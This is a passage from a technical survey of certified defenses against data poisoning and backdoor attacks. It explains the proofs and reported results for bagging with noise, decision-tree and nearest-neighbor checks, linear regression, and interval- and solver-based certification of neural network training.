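To calculate $H_\beta$ for the mixture, Rose and Oprea group the possible samples by the number $s$ of poisoned images they contain. With $m$ poisoned images among $n$, and samples of $k$ drawn with replacement, $s$ has a binomial distribution. A sample with $s$ poisoned images, together with the stamped test picture, has moved by at most $\sqrt{s\,\varepsilon^2 + \rho^2}$. This gives

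$$H_\beta \le \sum_{s=0}^{k} \text{Binom}\!\left(s;\, k, \tfrac{m}{n}\right) h_\beta\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{s\,\varepsilon^2 + \rho^2}}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $h_\beta(r)$ is the divergence between two Gaussian distributions whose centers are $r$ standard deviations apart:

$$h_\beta(r) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{2} - \frac{\ln\beta}{r}\right) - \beta\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{r}{2} - \frac{\ln\beta}{r}\right).$$

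The sum has only $k+1$ terms instead of $n^k$.

Suppose an attacker changes 260 of the 13,007 training images (2%) in the MNIST task of telling ones from sevens. The settings, which Rose and Oprea used, are samples of $k = 100$, noise $\sigma = 1$, and changes of size up to 1 to each poisoned image and to the test image.

- A sample contains two poisoned images on average. About 13% of samples contain none, 27% contain one and 27% contain two.
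- Even the samples without poison have moved by one standard deviation, because of the trigger. Those with one poisoned image have moved by 1.41, and those with two by 1.73.
- At $\beta = 1$, the weighted sum is about 0.59. A winner with 99% of the votes could then drop to 40%, so there is no certificate.
- At $\beta = 0.1$, the sum is about 0.918. The winner keeps at least $(0.99 - 0.918)/0.1$, or about 72%, and the prediction is certified.

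The choice of $\beta$ matters because it changes how the proof uses the vote. At $\beta = 1$, the proof allows the attack to take 59 points from any winner, even when the models are nearly unanimous. With a small $\beta$, the proof uses the fact that the losing answer was very rare before the attack.

RAB cannot certify the same example. Every model trains on all 260 changed images, so together with the trigger they move the data by $\sqrt{261} \approx 16$ standard deviations. Even 10,000 unanimous models certify a distance of only about three, which covers the trigger and seven or eight poisoned images. To cover $m$ images, RAB's noise has to grow in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt{m}$. With bagging, it only has to grow in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt{mk/n}$, because an average sample contains $mk/n$ poisoned images. In the example, $\sqrt{m}$ is about 16 and $\sqrt{mk/n}$ is about 1.4.

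The experiments support this. In classifying ones versus sevens, Rose and Oprea report that RAB's certified accuracy was trivial beyond 0.5% poisoned data, while their method's was still over 45% at 2%. Both results assume clean-label attacks without insertions or deletions.

RAB's results were much weaker on CIFAR-10, even though Rose and Oprea halved the allowed change to 0.5 for each training image and for the test image. At the smallest poisoning fraction in the comparison, RAB had 18.4% certified accuracy, compared with 10% accuracy for random guessing. At the next fraction, its certified accuracy was zero. On an easier task with only airplanes and birds, it fell from 63.5% to zero between the same two fractions. Bagging helps here too, but each CIFAR-10 model has to learn ten classes from 1,000 images, with noise of 0.5 or 0.75 on every color value. Because the images are so few and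 so noisy, the models are less accurate and their votes less decisive than on handwritten digits.

### How large a trigger the proofs can cover

Most triggers that a person could see are larger than these budgets in Euclidean distance. The single bright pixel that Gu and colleagues put on MNIST digits changes an image by at most 1, so it just fits. The 3×3 color pattern from the CIFAR-10 attack can change an image by up to 5.2, more than ten times the 0.5 in Rose and Oprea's experiment. For the DPA method with test-time noise, covering 5.2 with ten changed partitions and 99% agreement would require noise of about 2.4 on pixel values between 0 and 1, and few classifiers would recognize anything in an image that noisy.

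A limit on the size of each training change also quickly becomes less useful as it grows, and the Gaussian formula shows why the gain on MNIST nearly vanished at a size of 2. The noise in that experiment was 0.5, so a change of 1 moves an image by two standard deviations, and the proof counts one such image in a sample as 68% of an arbitrary replacement. A change of 2 moves the image by four standard deviations and counts as 95%. The guarantee is then little better than that of plain bagging, which assumes that the attacker can replace the image with anything.

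Rose and Oprea therefore recommend dropping the noise on training images when the changes are large, and relying on bagging alone. Bagging can't replace noise as a defense against the trigger, because it works by leaving the poisoned images out of most samples, and every model takes the test image as input. A developer could add noise to the test image only, which Rose and Oprea say their framework could accommodate, but the proof still fails if the trigger is too large for the noise, even when no training images are poisoned.

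Methods that count changed pixels avoid part of this problem, because a bright patch counts the same as a faint one. The CIFAR-10 pattern amounts to 27 changed color values for BagFlip and PECAN, and to nine pixels for feature partitioning. BagFlip still needs enough random flips to hide those changes, PECAN needs networks it can prove robust to them, and feature partitioning needs models that use only a fraction of the picture. These three methods are the better choice for a developer who expects patches, while the Gaussian methods are better suited to faint triggers spread over the whole picture.

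## Exact checks for decision trees, nearest neighbors and linear models

All the defenses so far change how the developer trains, by splitting the data, adding noise or combining many models. Other methods leave an ordinary learning algorithm as it is and work out what it would have predicted if trained on each dataset the attacker could have started from. Most of them assume that the attacker inserted up to $n$ examples, so the proof has to cover every way of deleting $n$ or fewer examples from the training set.

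Trying the deletions one by one is too slow even on tiny datasets. Iris, a set of flower measurements from three species, has 135 training examples in a common split, so there are 9,180 ways to delete one or two of them and 410,175 ways to delete up to three. Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, tried this on a nearest-neighbor classifier. With two suspect examples, it took an average of 51 minutes per test flower. With three, 14 of the 15 test flowers were still undecided after two hours each.

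### Decision trees

A decision tree classifies an input by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain pixel is brighter than some value. To build one, the learning algorithm picks the question that best separates the labels, splits the training examples by the answer, and does the same within each group.

Drews and colleagues wrote a tool, Antidote, that runs this learner on all the possible training sets at once. It represents them as a pair $\langle T, n \rangle$, where $T$ is the set of examples and $n$ is the maximum number that may be deleted. The learner's decisions depend only on counts, so Antidote can replace each number the learner computes with a range that covers every possible deletion. Programming-language researchers call this abstract interpretation. Antidote also follows only the test input's path through the tree, so it doesn't have to represent all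 possible trees.

The 13-point example from the first section shows how one split works. The points lie at 0 to 4 and 7 to 14 on a number line. Those at 0, 4, 11, 12, 13 and 14 are black and the other seven are white. The learner picks one threshold $c$ and separates the points that are at most $c$ from the rest. It scores each split by how mixed the two groups are, with a group of $w$ white and $b$ black points adding $2wb/(w+b)$ to the score. For $c = 10$, the lower group has seven white points and two black ones and the upper group is all black, so the score is $28/9 \approx 3.1$. This is the lowest possible score, so the learner chooses this split. The test input 5 falls in the lower group, and the tree predicts white.

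Now suppose an attacker may have inserted two of the points. Whichever two the defender deletes, $c = 10$ remains the best question. The share of white points in the lower group then ranges from 5/7, if both deleted points are white, to 1, if both are black. Since this share is always above one half, the answer is always "white".

The hard part is proving that $c = 10$ remains the best question. Antidote computes a range for each question's score, but the ranges are too wide because its arithmetic treats the parts of the formula as if they could vary independently. It puts the score for $c = 10$ between 0 and 5.1 and the score for $c = 3$ between 1.7 and 11.3. Because these ranges overlap, Antidote also has to consider $c = 3$, which would put the input 5 in a group with four white and five black points and give the answer "black". Antidote therefore can't prove that the prediction is safe,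 although it is.

A check is sound if everything it certifies is true, and complete if it certifies every true case. Antidote is sound but incomplete, so a failed proof may mean that poisoning could change the prediction or that the ranges were too wide.

Drews and colleagues tested Antidote on Iris, two breast-tumor datasets, and MNIST ones and sevens, in both grayscale and black and white. One version merges all the possible splits into a single description, and a slower version keeps them separate. For the digits, they tried to certify 100 test images. The table shows results for 64 inserted examples, about 0.5% of the training set. In the grayscale row, a digit counts as proved if either version succeeded.

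| Images | Tree depth | Accuracy of the tree | Version | Digits proved | Average time per digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale | 2 | 97.6% | either | 38 of 100 | about 800 seconds |
| Black and white | 3 | 97.8% | merged | 15 of 100 | 0.7 seconds |
| Black and white | 3 | 97.8% | separate | 52 of 100 | 32 seconds |

Enumeration would need more than $10^{174}$ training runs per digit. Grayscale pixels allow many more possible splits, and at depth 3 the slower version timed out on every grayscale digit with only 0.05% of the data poisoned. On Iris, few proofs succeeded at depth 1 because one group in that tree contains two species in equal numbers, so deleting a single example can change the prediction.

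### Missing records and wrong labels

*Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) extends Antidote to other faults in the data, such as missing records, wrong labels, or both. The user can limit a fault to one group, for example women with a negative label. If records may be missing, there are infinitely many possible training sets, because the missing records could contain anything, but the ranges can still be computed. If $c$ of $N$ records have a certain label and up to $m$ records are missing, the label's true share is between $c/(N+m)$ and $(c+m)/(N+m)$.

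The table gives the share of test inputs for which the extended tool proved that flipped labels could not change the prediction.

| Dataset | Training records | Accuracy of the tree | 0.2% of labels flipped | 0.4% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Consumption | 1,262 | 76% | 94.5% | 92.1% |
| Adult Income | 32,561 | 83% | 70.2% | 34.8% |
| COMPAS (predicting reoffending) | 4,629 | 64% | 47.8% | 20.6% |

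Percentages make the results on small datasets look better than they are, because 0.2% is two or three records in Drug Consumption and about 65 in Adult Income. Meyer and colleagues attribute the weak results on COMPAS to the data, in which even the best question separates the labels poorly.

They also found large differences in certification rates between demographic groups. With 0.4% of the COMPAS labels flipped, the tool certified 50.4% of predictions for white women and none for Black people. Overly wide ranges could have caused this gap, so they changed labels at random and looked for predictions that flipped. They found more for Black people, which suggests that much of the gap is real.

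### Nearest neighbors as voters

A $k$-nearest-neighbor classifier finds the $k$ training examples most similar to the test input and predicts their most common label. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020) observed in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* that this is already a vote in which each voter is a single training example, so the counting argument works without splitting the data or training extra models.

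An inserted example can replace only the farthest of the $k$ neighbors. If the attacker deletes a neighbor, the next-nearest example takes its place, and modifying an example also replaces at most one neighbor. After $r$ changes of any kind, at most $r$ votes are different, so DPA's formula applies. The certified radius is the winner's lead, minus one vote if the runner-up wins ties, divided by two and rounded down. Unlike in DPA, modifying an example counts as one change instead of two.

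Suppose 250 neighbors of a truck picture split into 140 trucks, 60 birds and 50 others, and "truck" wins ties. The radius is 40. No larger radius is possible against an attacker who can change labels, because relabeling 41 of the neighboring trucks as birds makes the vote 99 trucks to 101 birds. The check is thus sound and complete for a fixed $k$. If two examples are equally far from the test input, the classifier must choose between them by a rule that doesn't depend on the rest of the data, such as comparing their hashes.

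In a variant called radius nearest neighbors, every training example within a fixed distance votes. An inserted example can no longer push another example out of the vote, so it narrows the lead by only one vote. In the truck example, the prediction would withstand 80 insertions, but still only 40 modified images.

The variant also allows a collective certificate. Suppose the classifier labels one picture "truck" and another "bird", each with a lead of five votes, and ties go against both. Modifying three training examples can overturn either prediction alone. To overturn both, the attacker could use the three examples to add three votes against each prediction, which cuts both leads to two. Closing them would also require removing two trucks from the first picture's neighborhood and two birds from the second's, but the attacker can make only three removals, so at least one prediction survives.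 This argument is sound but not complete. With 1,000 poisoned examples on MNIST, it raised certified accuracy by 15.1 percentage points.

Jia, Liu and colleagues also certified test images with a white square in the corner. Certified accuracy was about the same as on clean images, because the square did not change a clean classifier's predictions. The section "Theorems on how much poisoning any defense can withstand" compares these certificates with DPA's.

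### When the attacker can influence k

The proof assumes that the developer fixed $k$ without looking at the data. In practice, developers usually tune it by cross-validation. They divide the training set into, say, ten parts, predict the labels in each part from the other nine, and keep the $k$ with the fewest errors. Poisoned examples far from the test input can then change the prediction by changing $k$, an attack the vote-count certificate doesn't cover. If the attack moves $k$ from 3 to 5, two more neighbors vote, and they may reverse the result.

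Li, Wang and Wang (2022), in *Verifying the Robustness of KNNs against Data-Poisoning Attacks*, gave the first sound method for proving the robustness of the whole nearest-neighbor procedure, including the tuning of $k$. For each candidate $k$, they compute the lowest and highest error count that any allowed deletion could produce. They discard a candidate only if another is certain to do better, then check that the prediction stays the same for every remaining $k$. The method is incomplete because it may keep values of $k$ that tuning would not choose under any allowed deletion.

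Li and colleagues' 2023 method adds a search for counterexamples. It first tries a quick proof that skips cross-validation. For every candidate $k$, it takes the $k+n$ nearest neighbors, deletes $n$ votes for the winning label, and checks whether that label still wins. If the same label wins for every $k$, the prediction is safe. Otherwise, the method computes the minimum number of neighbors an attack would have to involve and tests only deletions that involve at least that many. If one changes the prediction, the method returns it as a counterexample. With unlimited time the search would settle every case, but they stopped it after 30 minutes per input.

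| Dataset | Training examples | Budget (insertions) | Proved safe | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 135 | 3 | 86.6% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Digits (small images) | 1,617 | 16 | 80.0% | 19.0% | 1.0% |
| HAR (phone motion sensors) | 9,784 | 97 | 71.8% | 26.8% | 0.8% |
| Letter | 18,999 | 190 | 5.6% | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 180 | 75.0% | 23.0% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 150 | 36.0% | 64.0% | 0.0% |

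The 2022 method had left 64% of the CIFAR-10 inputs and 25% of the MNIST inputs undecided. The newer method certified almost no additional predictions on these datasets, and the search showed that most of the remaining ones are vulnerable, so the old method had found nearly all the safe ones. For CIFAR-10, a counterexample means that removing some group of at most 150 training images would change the prediction, not that anyone poisoned the data.

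### Limiting the average damage to a linear classifier

The earliest of these methods bounds average performance and doesn't certify single predictions. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) studied a defender who removes outliers and then trains a linear classifier, which classifies by a weighted sum of the features. The sphere filter removes examples too far from the center of their class. The slab filter measures that distance only along the line between the two class centers.

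The attacker adds $\epsilon n$ examples to $n$ clean ones. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, where the loss measures how badly the model fits an example and is never negative. The trained model's loss on the clean data therefore can't exceed the total loss that any other model $\theta$ would have on the clean and poisoned data together. Each poisoned example that passes the filter adds at most the largest loss possible inside the allowed region $\mathcal{F}$. For every $\theta$, the average loss after the attack is thus at most about

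$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{clean}} \ell(\theta; x, y) + \epsilon \max_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{F}} \ell(\theta; x, y).$$

The defender searches for the $\theta$ that minimizes this bound. At each step, the search finds the most damaging allowed example for the current model, and together these examples form an actual attack. If the attack's damage is close to the bound, the bound is tight.

The bound is approximate, and so not strictly sound, because it treats the loss on the clean training data as the loss on new data and assumes that the filter doesn't throw out clean examples that matter. The calculation also needs the clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for judging a defense at the design stage.

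For MNIST ones and sevens and for the Dogfish photographs, the bounds on test error were 7% and 10% even when the attacker added 30% poisoned data. The strongest attack tested reached 4%. Movie reviews from IMDB were much easier to attack, and 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews have almost 90,000 word features, many of them irrelevant, which gives an attacker many ways to create poisoned data that passes the filter.

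These figures assume a filter that knows the true class centers. If the defender computes the centers from the poisoned data, the attacker can shift them, rotating the slab so that it lets more harmful examples through. In that case, 30% poison raised the error on ones and sevens to 40%, though the defense still worked with up to about 5% poison. Koh and colleagues later left open whether the framework could include other filters, such as one that removes examples with a high loss.

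Even a tight bound on average loss doesn't rule out a backdoor, which barely affects ordinary inputs.

### Exact answers for linear regression

If the attacker can change only labels, single predictions of a linear regression model can be checked exactly. As in the method of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights depend only on the features. *Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) uses this without adding noise. Changing a label moves the prediction by the change times the label's weight, whatever happens to the other labels. The worst attack on $k$ labels therefore changes the $k$ labels that can move the prediction the furthest in one direction.

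In their small example, the labels are 3 and 4 and the weights for a test input are −1 and 2, so the prediction is $-3 + 8 = 5$. The attacker may change one label by up to 1. Changing the first label moves the prediction by at most 1, and changing the second moves it by at most 2, so the prediction stays between 3 and 7. The prediction is therefore certified if the user tolerates a difference of 3. If the user tolerates only 1, the method returns altered labels that move the prediction by more than that. The check is sound and complete for both regression and two-class classification.

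The exact check has to be redone for every test input, so Meyer and colleagues also offer a faster version. It computes once the range of values that each model coefficient could take under the allowed label changes, and then checks any number of inputs against these ranges. It assumes that all the coefficients can reach their extremes at the same time, which may be impossible for any single attack. The faster version is therefore sound but incomplete, meaning that every prediction it certifies is robust, but it may fail to certify some robust predictions.

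The developer can also make the model itself more robust. *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (2023) reports that in ridge regression, a common variant of linear regression, the penalty on large coefficients makes the model more robust to wrong labels but less accurate.

### Trusted features for images

Linear models and nearest neighbors allow exact or nearly exact proofs because a developer can trace how one example affects the answer. For photographs, these methods need good features, which the proofs take as given. In their main experiments, Jia, Liu and colleagues avoided pretrained networks because someone could have poisoned them. They instead used a fixed formula that summarizes the directions of edges in an image, which an attacker can't poison.

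A separate test on CIFAR-10 used features from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. These features raised the certified accuracy of the $k$-nearest-neighbor classifier by 43.0 percentage points at 500 poisoned examples. This result assumes that nobody had poisoned CLIP.

If the developer trains the feature network on the suspect images instead, one stamped image could affect every vote, so the vote count fails as it does in SS-DPA, the label-only version of DPA. A backdoor in the network could also give every stamped truck features similar to those of birds. Nearly all the neighbors would then vote "bird", and the wrong answer would have a large certified radius.

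## Checking the training of a neural network

Neural networks have no formula like the one that lets a developer check linear regression exactly. Training adjusts every weight (numerical parameter) thousands of times, and each adjustment depends on the current weights, which earlier examples have influenced. One poisoned example can therefore affect every later step.

Several methods track the network's weights through training instead of tracking the possible training sets. They compute a range for each weight that contains every value it could reach on any training set within the poison budget. If every network with weights in these ranges gives the same answer to a test input, poisoning within this budget cannot change that answer. This gives a white-box certificate for a single network, without voting or added noise.

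### Training with ranges instead of numbers

In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues apply this idea to gradient descent. Their method, Abstract Gradient Training (AGT), replaces each number in the calculation with a range, much as Antidote does for decision trees. It starts from the network's initial weights, which it treats as known, and handles each batch of examples as follows:

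1. For each example, find the lowest and highest gradient it could produce with weights anywhere in their current ranges. This accounts for poison in earlier batches.
2. Do the same again, assuming that the attacker has also altered this example as much as the budget allows.
3. For each weight, assume that the attacker altered the $n$ examples that make the most difference, and average the gradients. This gives a lowest and a highest average gradient.
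4. Update the ranges. The new top of a weight's range is the old top minus the learning rate times the lowest gradient, and the new bottom is the old bottom minus the learning rate times the highest.

If the attacker can replace an example with anything, its gradient could be arbitrarily large and step 2 has no finite answer. The developer then has to shorten long gradients to a fixed limit, as in DP-SGD.

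Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and predicts $wx$ for an input $x$. It trains on one batch of four examples, all with $x = 1$ and label 1, and the attacker may change one label to any value between 0 and 2. The error on an example with label $y$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(wx - y)^2$, so its gradient with respect to $w$ is $(wx - y)x$. The weight starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5.

In the first step, each clean example has a gradient of −1 and the poisoned one has a gradient between −2 and 0. The average is between −1.25 and −0.75, so the new weight is between 0.375 and 0.625. This range is exact, because the attacker can reach both ends of it.

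In the second step, the weight is a range. A clean gradient is now between −0.625 and −0.375, and the poisoned one is between −1.625 and 0.625. The average is between −0.875 and −0.125, so AGT's new range for the weight runs from 0.4375 to 1.0625. Training can't reach either end. A larger weight has a larger gradient, so it rises less in this step, but the interval arithmetic ignores this and combines the highest weight with the gradient of the lowest one.

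| Training step | AGT's range for the weight | Range that training can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 to 0.625 | 0.375 to 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.438 to 1.063 | 0.563 to 0.938 |
| 3 | 0.281 to 1.469 | 0.656 to 1.094 |
| 4 | −0.078 to 1.953 | 0.703 to 1.172 |
| 10 | −13.2 to 15.2 | 0.749 to 1.249 |

Suppose the model answers "yes" whenever its output is positive. For $x = 1$ it answers "yes" at every step, whatever the attacker does, but AGT can prove this only for the first three steps. By the tenth step, its bound is vacuous.

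### Why the ranges keep widening

The same thing happens in larger networks. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *FullCert*, point out that subtracting one range from another always adds their widths. If $r_t$ is the half-width of a weight's range after step $t$, $\lambda$ is the learning rate and $g_t$ is the half-width of the gradient's range, then

$$r_{t+1} = r_t + \lambda g_t,$$

so a range can never shrink, even when real training would settle down. They also show that the calculation can start to diverge once the range overlaps the weights that fit the data best. In the example, those weights lie between 0.75 and 1.25. AGT's range first overlaps them at step 2, and from then on its lower end falls.

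AGT's ranges are also loose for networks with many weights because it picks the worst $n$ examples separately for each weight, although no single attack is likely to be the worst for all of them. The ranges loosen quickly with each added layer, and they are looser for tasks with many classes than for two-class tasks or regression. To get a useful certificate, the developer often has to train with larger batches, which dilute the poisoned examples, or make fewer passes over the data than usual.

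### What AGT certified

AGT's bound for $n$ altered examples per batch holds for an attacker who alters $n$ examples in every batch, and so also for one who alters only $n$ in the whole training set. Computing the bound typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training.

The most realistic tests start from a network that the developer already trusts. In one, Sosnin and colleagues trained a network with two convolutional layers and a dense layer of 100 neurons to tell normal from abnormal retinal scans. They left out the rarest disease at first, then retrained only the dense layer with scans of that disease, which the attacker might have poisoned. Each batch had 6,000 scans, half of them suspect. With roughly 500 altered scans per batch and changes of up to 0.02 per pixel, the certified accuracy fell to that of the original network, so the developer could no longer prove that the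 new data had helped. With label flips alone, this happened at about 600 flips per batch, or 20% of the suspect scans.

The same network was much weaker against triggers. Even without poisoned data, a change of 0.009 per pixel in the test image lowered the certified accuracy below 50%. For another network, which predicts steering angles from road images, the bound on the error also got worse as the number of suspect labels grew.

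On MNIST, where AGT could be compared with other defenses against label flips, it did better than the randomized smoothing of Rosenfeld and colleagues when few labels were flipped. It did not beat DPA at any number of flips tested, though DPA trained 3,000 models and AGT only one.

### Small changes to every example

FullCert also uses ranges. AGT can limit how many examples the attacker alters, whereas FullCert lets the attacker alter every training example by at most $\epsilon$ in each feature, and the test input in the same way. Lorenz and colleagues treat training and prediction as one calculation and carry the ranges through it, so FullCert gives a joint certificate.

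FullCert was tested on Two-Moons, a synthetic dataset of two interleaving half circles of points, and on MNIST ones and sevens. Starting from an untrained network, it certified 75% accuracy on Two-Moons with changes of up to 0.001 per feature, and 60% on the digits with changes of up to 0.0001 per pixel. Guessing gets about 50% on either task.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels is about 0.004, 40 times the budget of 0.0001. An attacker who has to submit ordinary image files cannot make a change that small, so any real attack on the digits would exceed the budget. The bright pixel in the BadNets attack exceeds it by a factor of 10,000.

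Lorenz and colleagues compared FullCert with BagFlip, the defense that combines random samples with random flips, and found that each worked only against the kind of attacker it was designed for. They also note that their software does not control rounding errors, which could in principle invalidate a certificate, but they expect the effect to be negligible.

### Solving each step exactly

Most of the slack in the one-weight example comes from treating the weight and its gradient as if they were independent. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) avoids this by writing one complete training step as a set of equations and inequalities. A solver (an optimization program) then finds the lowest and highest value that each weight can have after the step. In the example, this would give the true range in the right-hand column at every step. With several weights, some slack remains because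 the method keeps only a separate range for each weight between steps and does not record which combinations of values can occur together.

The table compares certified accuracy when the attacker can change every training example slightly and the test input stays fixed.

| Dataset | Largest change per feature | AGT | FullCert | MIBP-Cert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Moons | 0.0001 | 83.8% | 83.9% | 83.3% |
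| Two-Moons | 0.01 | 69.0% | 71.5% | 81.4% |
| Iris (three species) | 0.02 | not tested | 64% | 68% |
| Breast cancer | 0.001 | not tested | 83% | 94% |
| Breast cancer | 0.01 | not tested | 38% | 51% |

The exact steps matter most at the larger budgets. They also take far more computation, even for the two-layer networks used here, because the solver has to solve two optimization problems for every weight at every step. At a budget of 0.1, it explored 36 branches of the search during the first two training steps with a batch size of 10, and 174,552 with a batch size of 100.

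MIBP-Cert can also handle more specific doubts about the data. Lorenz and colleagues trained a model on 714 survey responses about health and aging, some of which lacked answers to the mental health questions. They proved that 98.6% of predictions would stay the same whatever valid values the missing answers took. If people might instead have rated their mental health one level too high, the figure was 91.5%. The model was right only 56.3% of the time, so many of these stable predictions are wrong.

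In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) added similar solver-based bounds to AGT and extended it from poisoning to privacy and data deletion requests. All three problems depend on how much the trained model can change when a few training examples change.

### The whole of training as one optimization problem

The remaining slack disappears if the solver handles every training step at once. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues do this with a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables can be any number and others must be whole numbers. It has three parts:

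- **The attack.** Each training example has a variable that is 1 if the attacker altered it and 0 if not, and these variables add up to at most $n$. Other variables stand for the altered features and labels.
- **The training run.** Equations tie the weights after each step to the weights before it. A neuron that outputs zero for negative inputs needs a yes-or-no variable to record whether it is active.
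- **The test.** Further variables record whether the trained model gets each test input wrong, and the solver maximizes the number of errors.

Every solution the solver finds is a real attack, and the solver also maintains an upper limit on the damage that any attack could do. This limit is always valid, so the method is sound even if the developer stops it early. When the damage from the best attack found equals the limit, the answer is exact, so the method is also complete given unlimited time.

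The solver's running time limits this approach. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues used models with a single linear layer and gave the solver one hour per problem. The training sets had 80 examples (two Iris species), 320 (diabetes patients) and 100 (a version of Two-Moons). On Two-Moons, the solver could prove which attack was worst only when fewer than six labels were flipped, though it still gave a valid bound for larger numbers. The range-based methods certified 0% accuracy in all these settings, partly because each poisoned example has more influence in a small dataset.

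Faster solvers are unlikely to remove this limit. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) proved that, when the attacker knows only which family of models the developer uses, finding how many label flips a prediction can withstand is NP-complete even for linear classifiers. Scaling up therefore requires some extra assumption about the learner.

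### Very wide networks

One such assumption is that the network is extremely wide. As the layers get wider, each weight moves less during training, and in the limit of infinite width the trained network gives the same answers as a much simpler kind of model, a kernel method. A kernel is a formula for how similar two inputs are. Here it is the neural tangent kernel, which compares how strongly the two inputs pull on the same weights at the start of training. For a network with two classes and a suitable loss, the equivalent model is a support vector machine, which scores a test input $t$ by

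$$\text{score}(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\, Q_{ti}.$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of training example $i$, either $1$ or $-1$, and $Q_{ti}$ is the similarity between that example and the test input. Training sets the influence $\alpha_i$ of each example, between 0 and a cap $C$. The sign of the score is the predicted label.

Flipping a label changes that example's own term and can also change the influence of every other example. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) handle both effects exactly in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*. The training problem of a support vector machine has conditions that hold only at its solution. Their method, LabelCert, adds these conditions to a mixed-integer program and uses a solver to find the worst labels. They describe it as the first exact certificate for neural networks against a poisoning attack.

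The program needs three yes-or-no variables per label, so it can handle a few hundred labels at most. It suits graph neural networks, which classify linked items and often have few labels. Sabanayagam and colleagues used ten labeled papers from each of the two largest classes of the Cora-ML citation network. Against a single flipped label, the most robust graph network had 79.1% certified accuracy, compared with 22.7% for an ordinary network that ignored the links.

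Sabanayagam and colleagues could not certify any individual prediction against four flipped training labels. But they proved with a collective certificate that more than 40% of the predictions would stay the same under any single set of four flips. That percentage barely changed between four flips and five, and they don't know why.

QPCert, from *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024), uses the same kernel to certify against attackers who change node features in a graph, including backdoor attackers. It is sound but incomplete because it solves a relaxation of the problem.

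### When the check becomes a simple count

A small cap $C$ means strong regularization, so that no example can have much influence. Mohgaonkar and colleagues proved that the calculation becomes easy if

$$C \cdot \max_i \sum_j |Q_{ij}| \le 1.$$

Raising an example's influence $\alpha_i$ improves the training objective by 1 per unit, and its interaction with the other examples can reduce this gain by at most the left-hand side. Under this condition, raising the influence never worsens the objective, so training raises every $\alpha_i$ to the cap, whatever the labels are. The attacker can then change only the signs of the terms in the score.

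The worst attack is now easy to find. Suppose six training labels contribute 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and −3 to the score for "truck", a total of 12. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution, so flipping the 5 lowers the score to 2, and flipping the 4 as well lowers it to −6. Changing the prediction takes two flips, so the certified radius is exactly 1. Mohgaonkar and colleagues call this method ScaLabelCert. It sorts the contributions and counts how many of the largest are needed to exceed half the total. With more than two classes, it repeats the count for each rival label and takes the smallest result.

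This is fast enough for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, and it let a single model keep some certified accuracy with 1,000 labels flipped, or 2% of the data. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also ran AGT on a linear layer with the same image features. ScaLabelCert certified much higher accuracy than AGT, although the two models were not identical.

The network in this experiment, however, has only one hidden layer and no nonlinear activation, and its inputs are the features from SS-DPA's shared network. With the influences all equal, the score for each class is the test image's total similarity to the training images with that label. Mohgaonkar and colleagues note that the model amounts to a weighted nearest-neighbor vote. Most of the learning happens earlier, in the shared network.

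### From infinite to finite networks

For a network whose narrowest layer has $w$ neurons, the output differs from that of the kernel model by an amount on the order of $\ln w / \sqrt{w}$, with a probability that approaches 1 as the network gets wider. Increasing $w$ from 1,000 to a million reduces this amount by a factor of only about 16. Because the result gives a rate without a constant, a developer can't tell from it alone whether the gap for a particular network is smaller than the margin of a given prediction, so the exact certificate is at best a good approximation for that network.

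The kernel also stays fixed during training, so an infinitely wide network doesn't learn new features from the data as ordinary networks do. LabelCert and ScaLabelCert give no guarantee against stamped images, even at infinite width, because they cover only changes to the labels.

AGT, FullCert and MIBP-Cert do apply to finite networks, for one choice of initial weights and one order of the examples. The number of training steps and the size of the budget limit their use. They are most useful when the developer trusts most of the network and retrains only a small part of it for a short time, as with the retinal scans.

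A finite network can also be part of an ensemble that predicts by vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues used AGT to check how many flips each linear classifier in a small CIFAR-10 ensemble withstands, and this certified substantially more than counting votes alone. They had to rerun AGT for each number of flips, so they tried it with only a few partitions.

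## Certificates for reinforcement learning and recommender systems

The certificates so far protect one answer to one input, but some models produce a long series of decisions or a ranked list. A game-playing program picks hundreds of actions in a row, and one changed action early on can lead to situations the original program would never have reached, so developers want a lower limit on the final score. A film recommender lists perhaps ten titles, and an attack may replace three and leave seven, so developers want to know how many of the original titles will remain.

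### Voting on actions

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, or state, to collect as much reward as possible. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from recordings of earlier runs, called trajectories, which list the states, actions and rewards in order. An attacker who supplies some of the trajectories can poison the policy.

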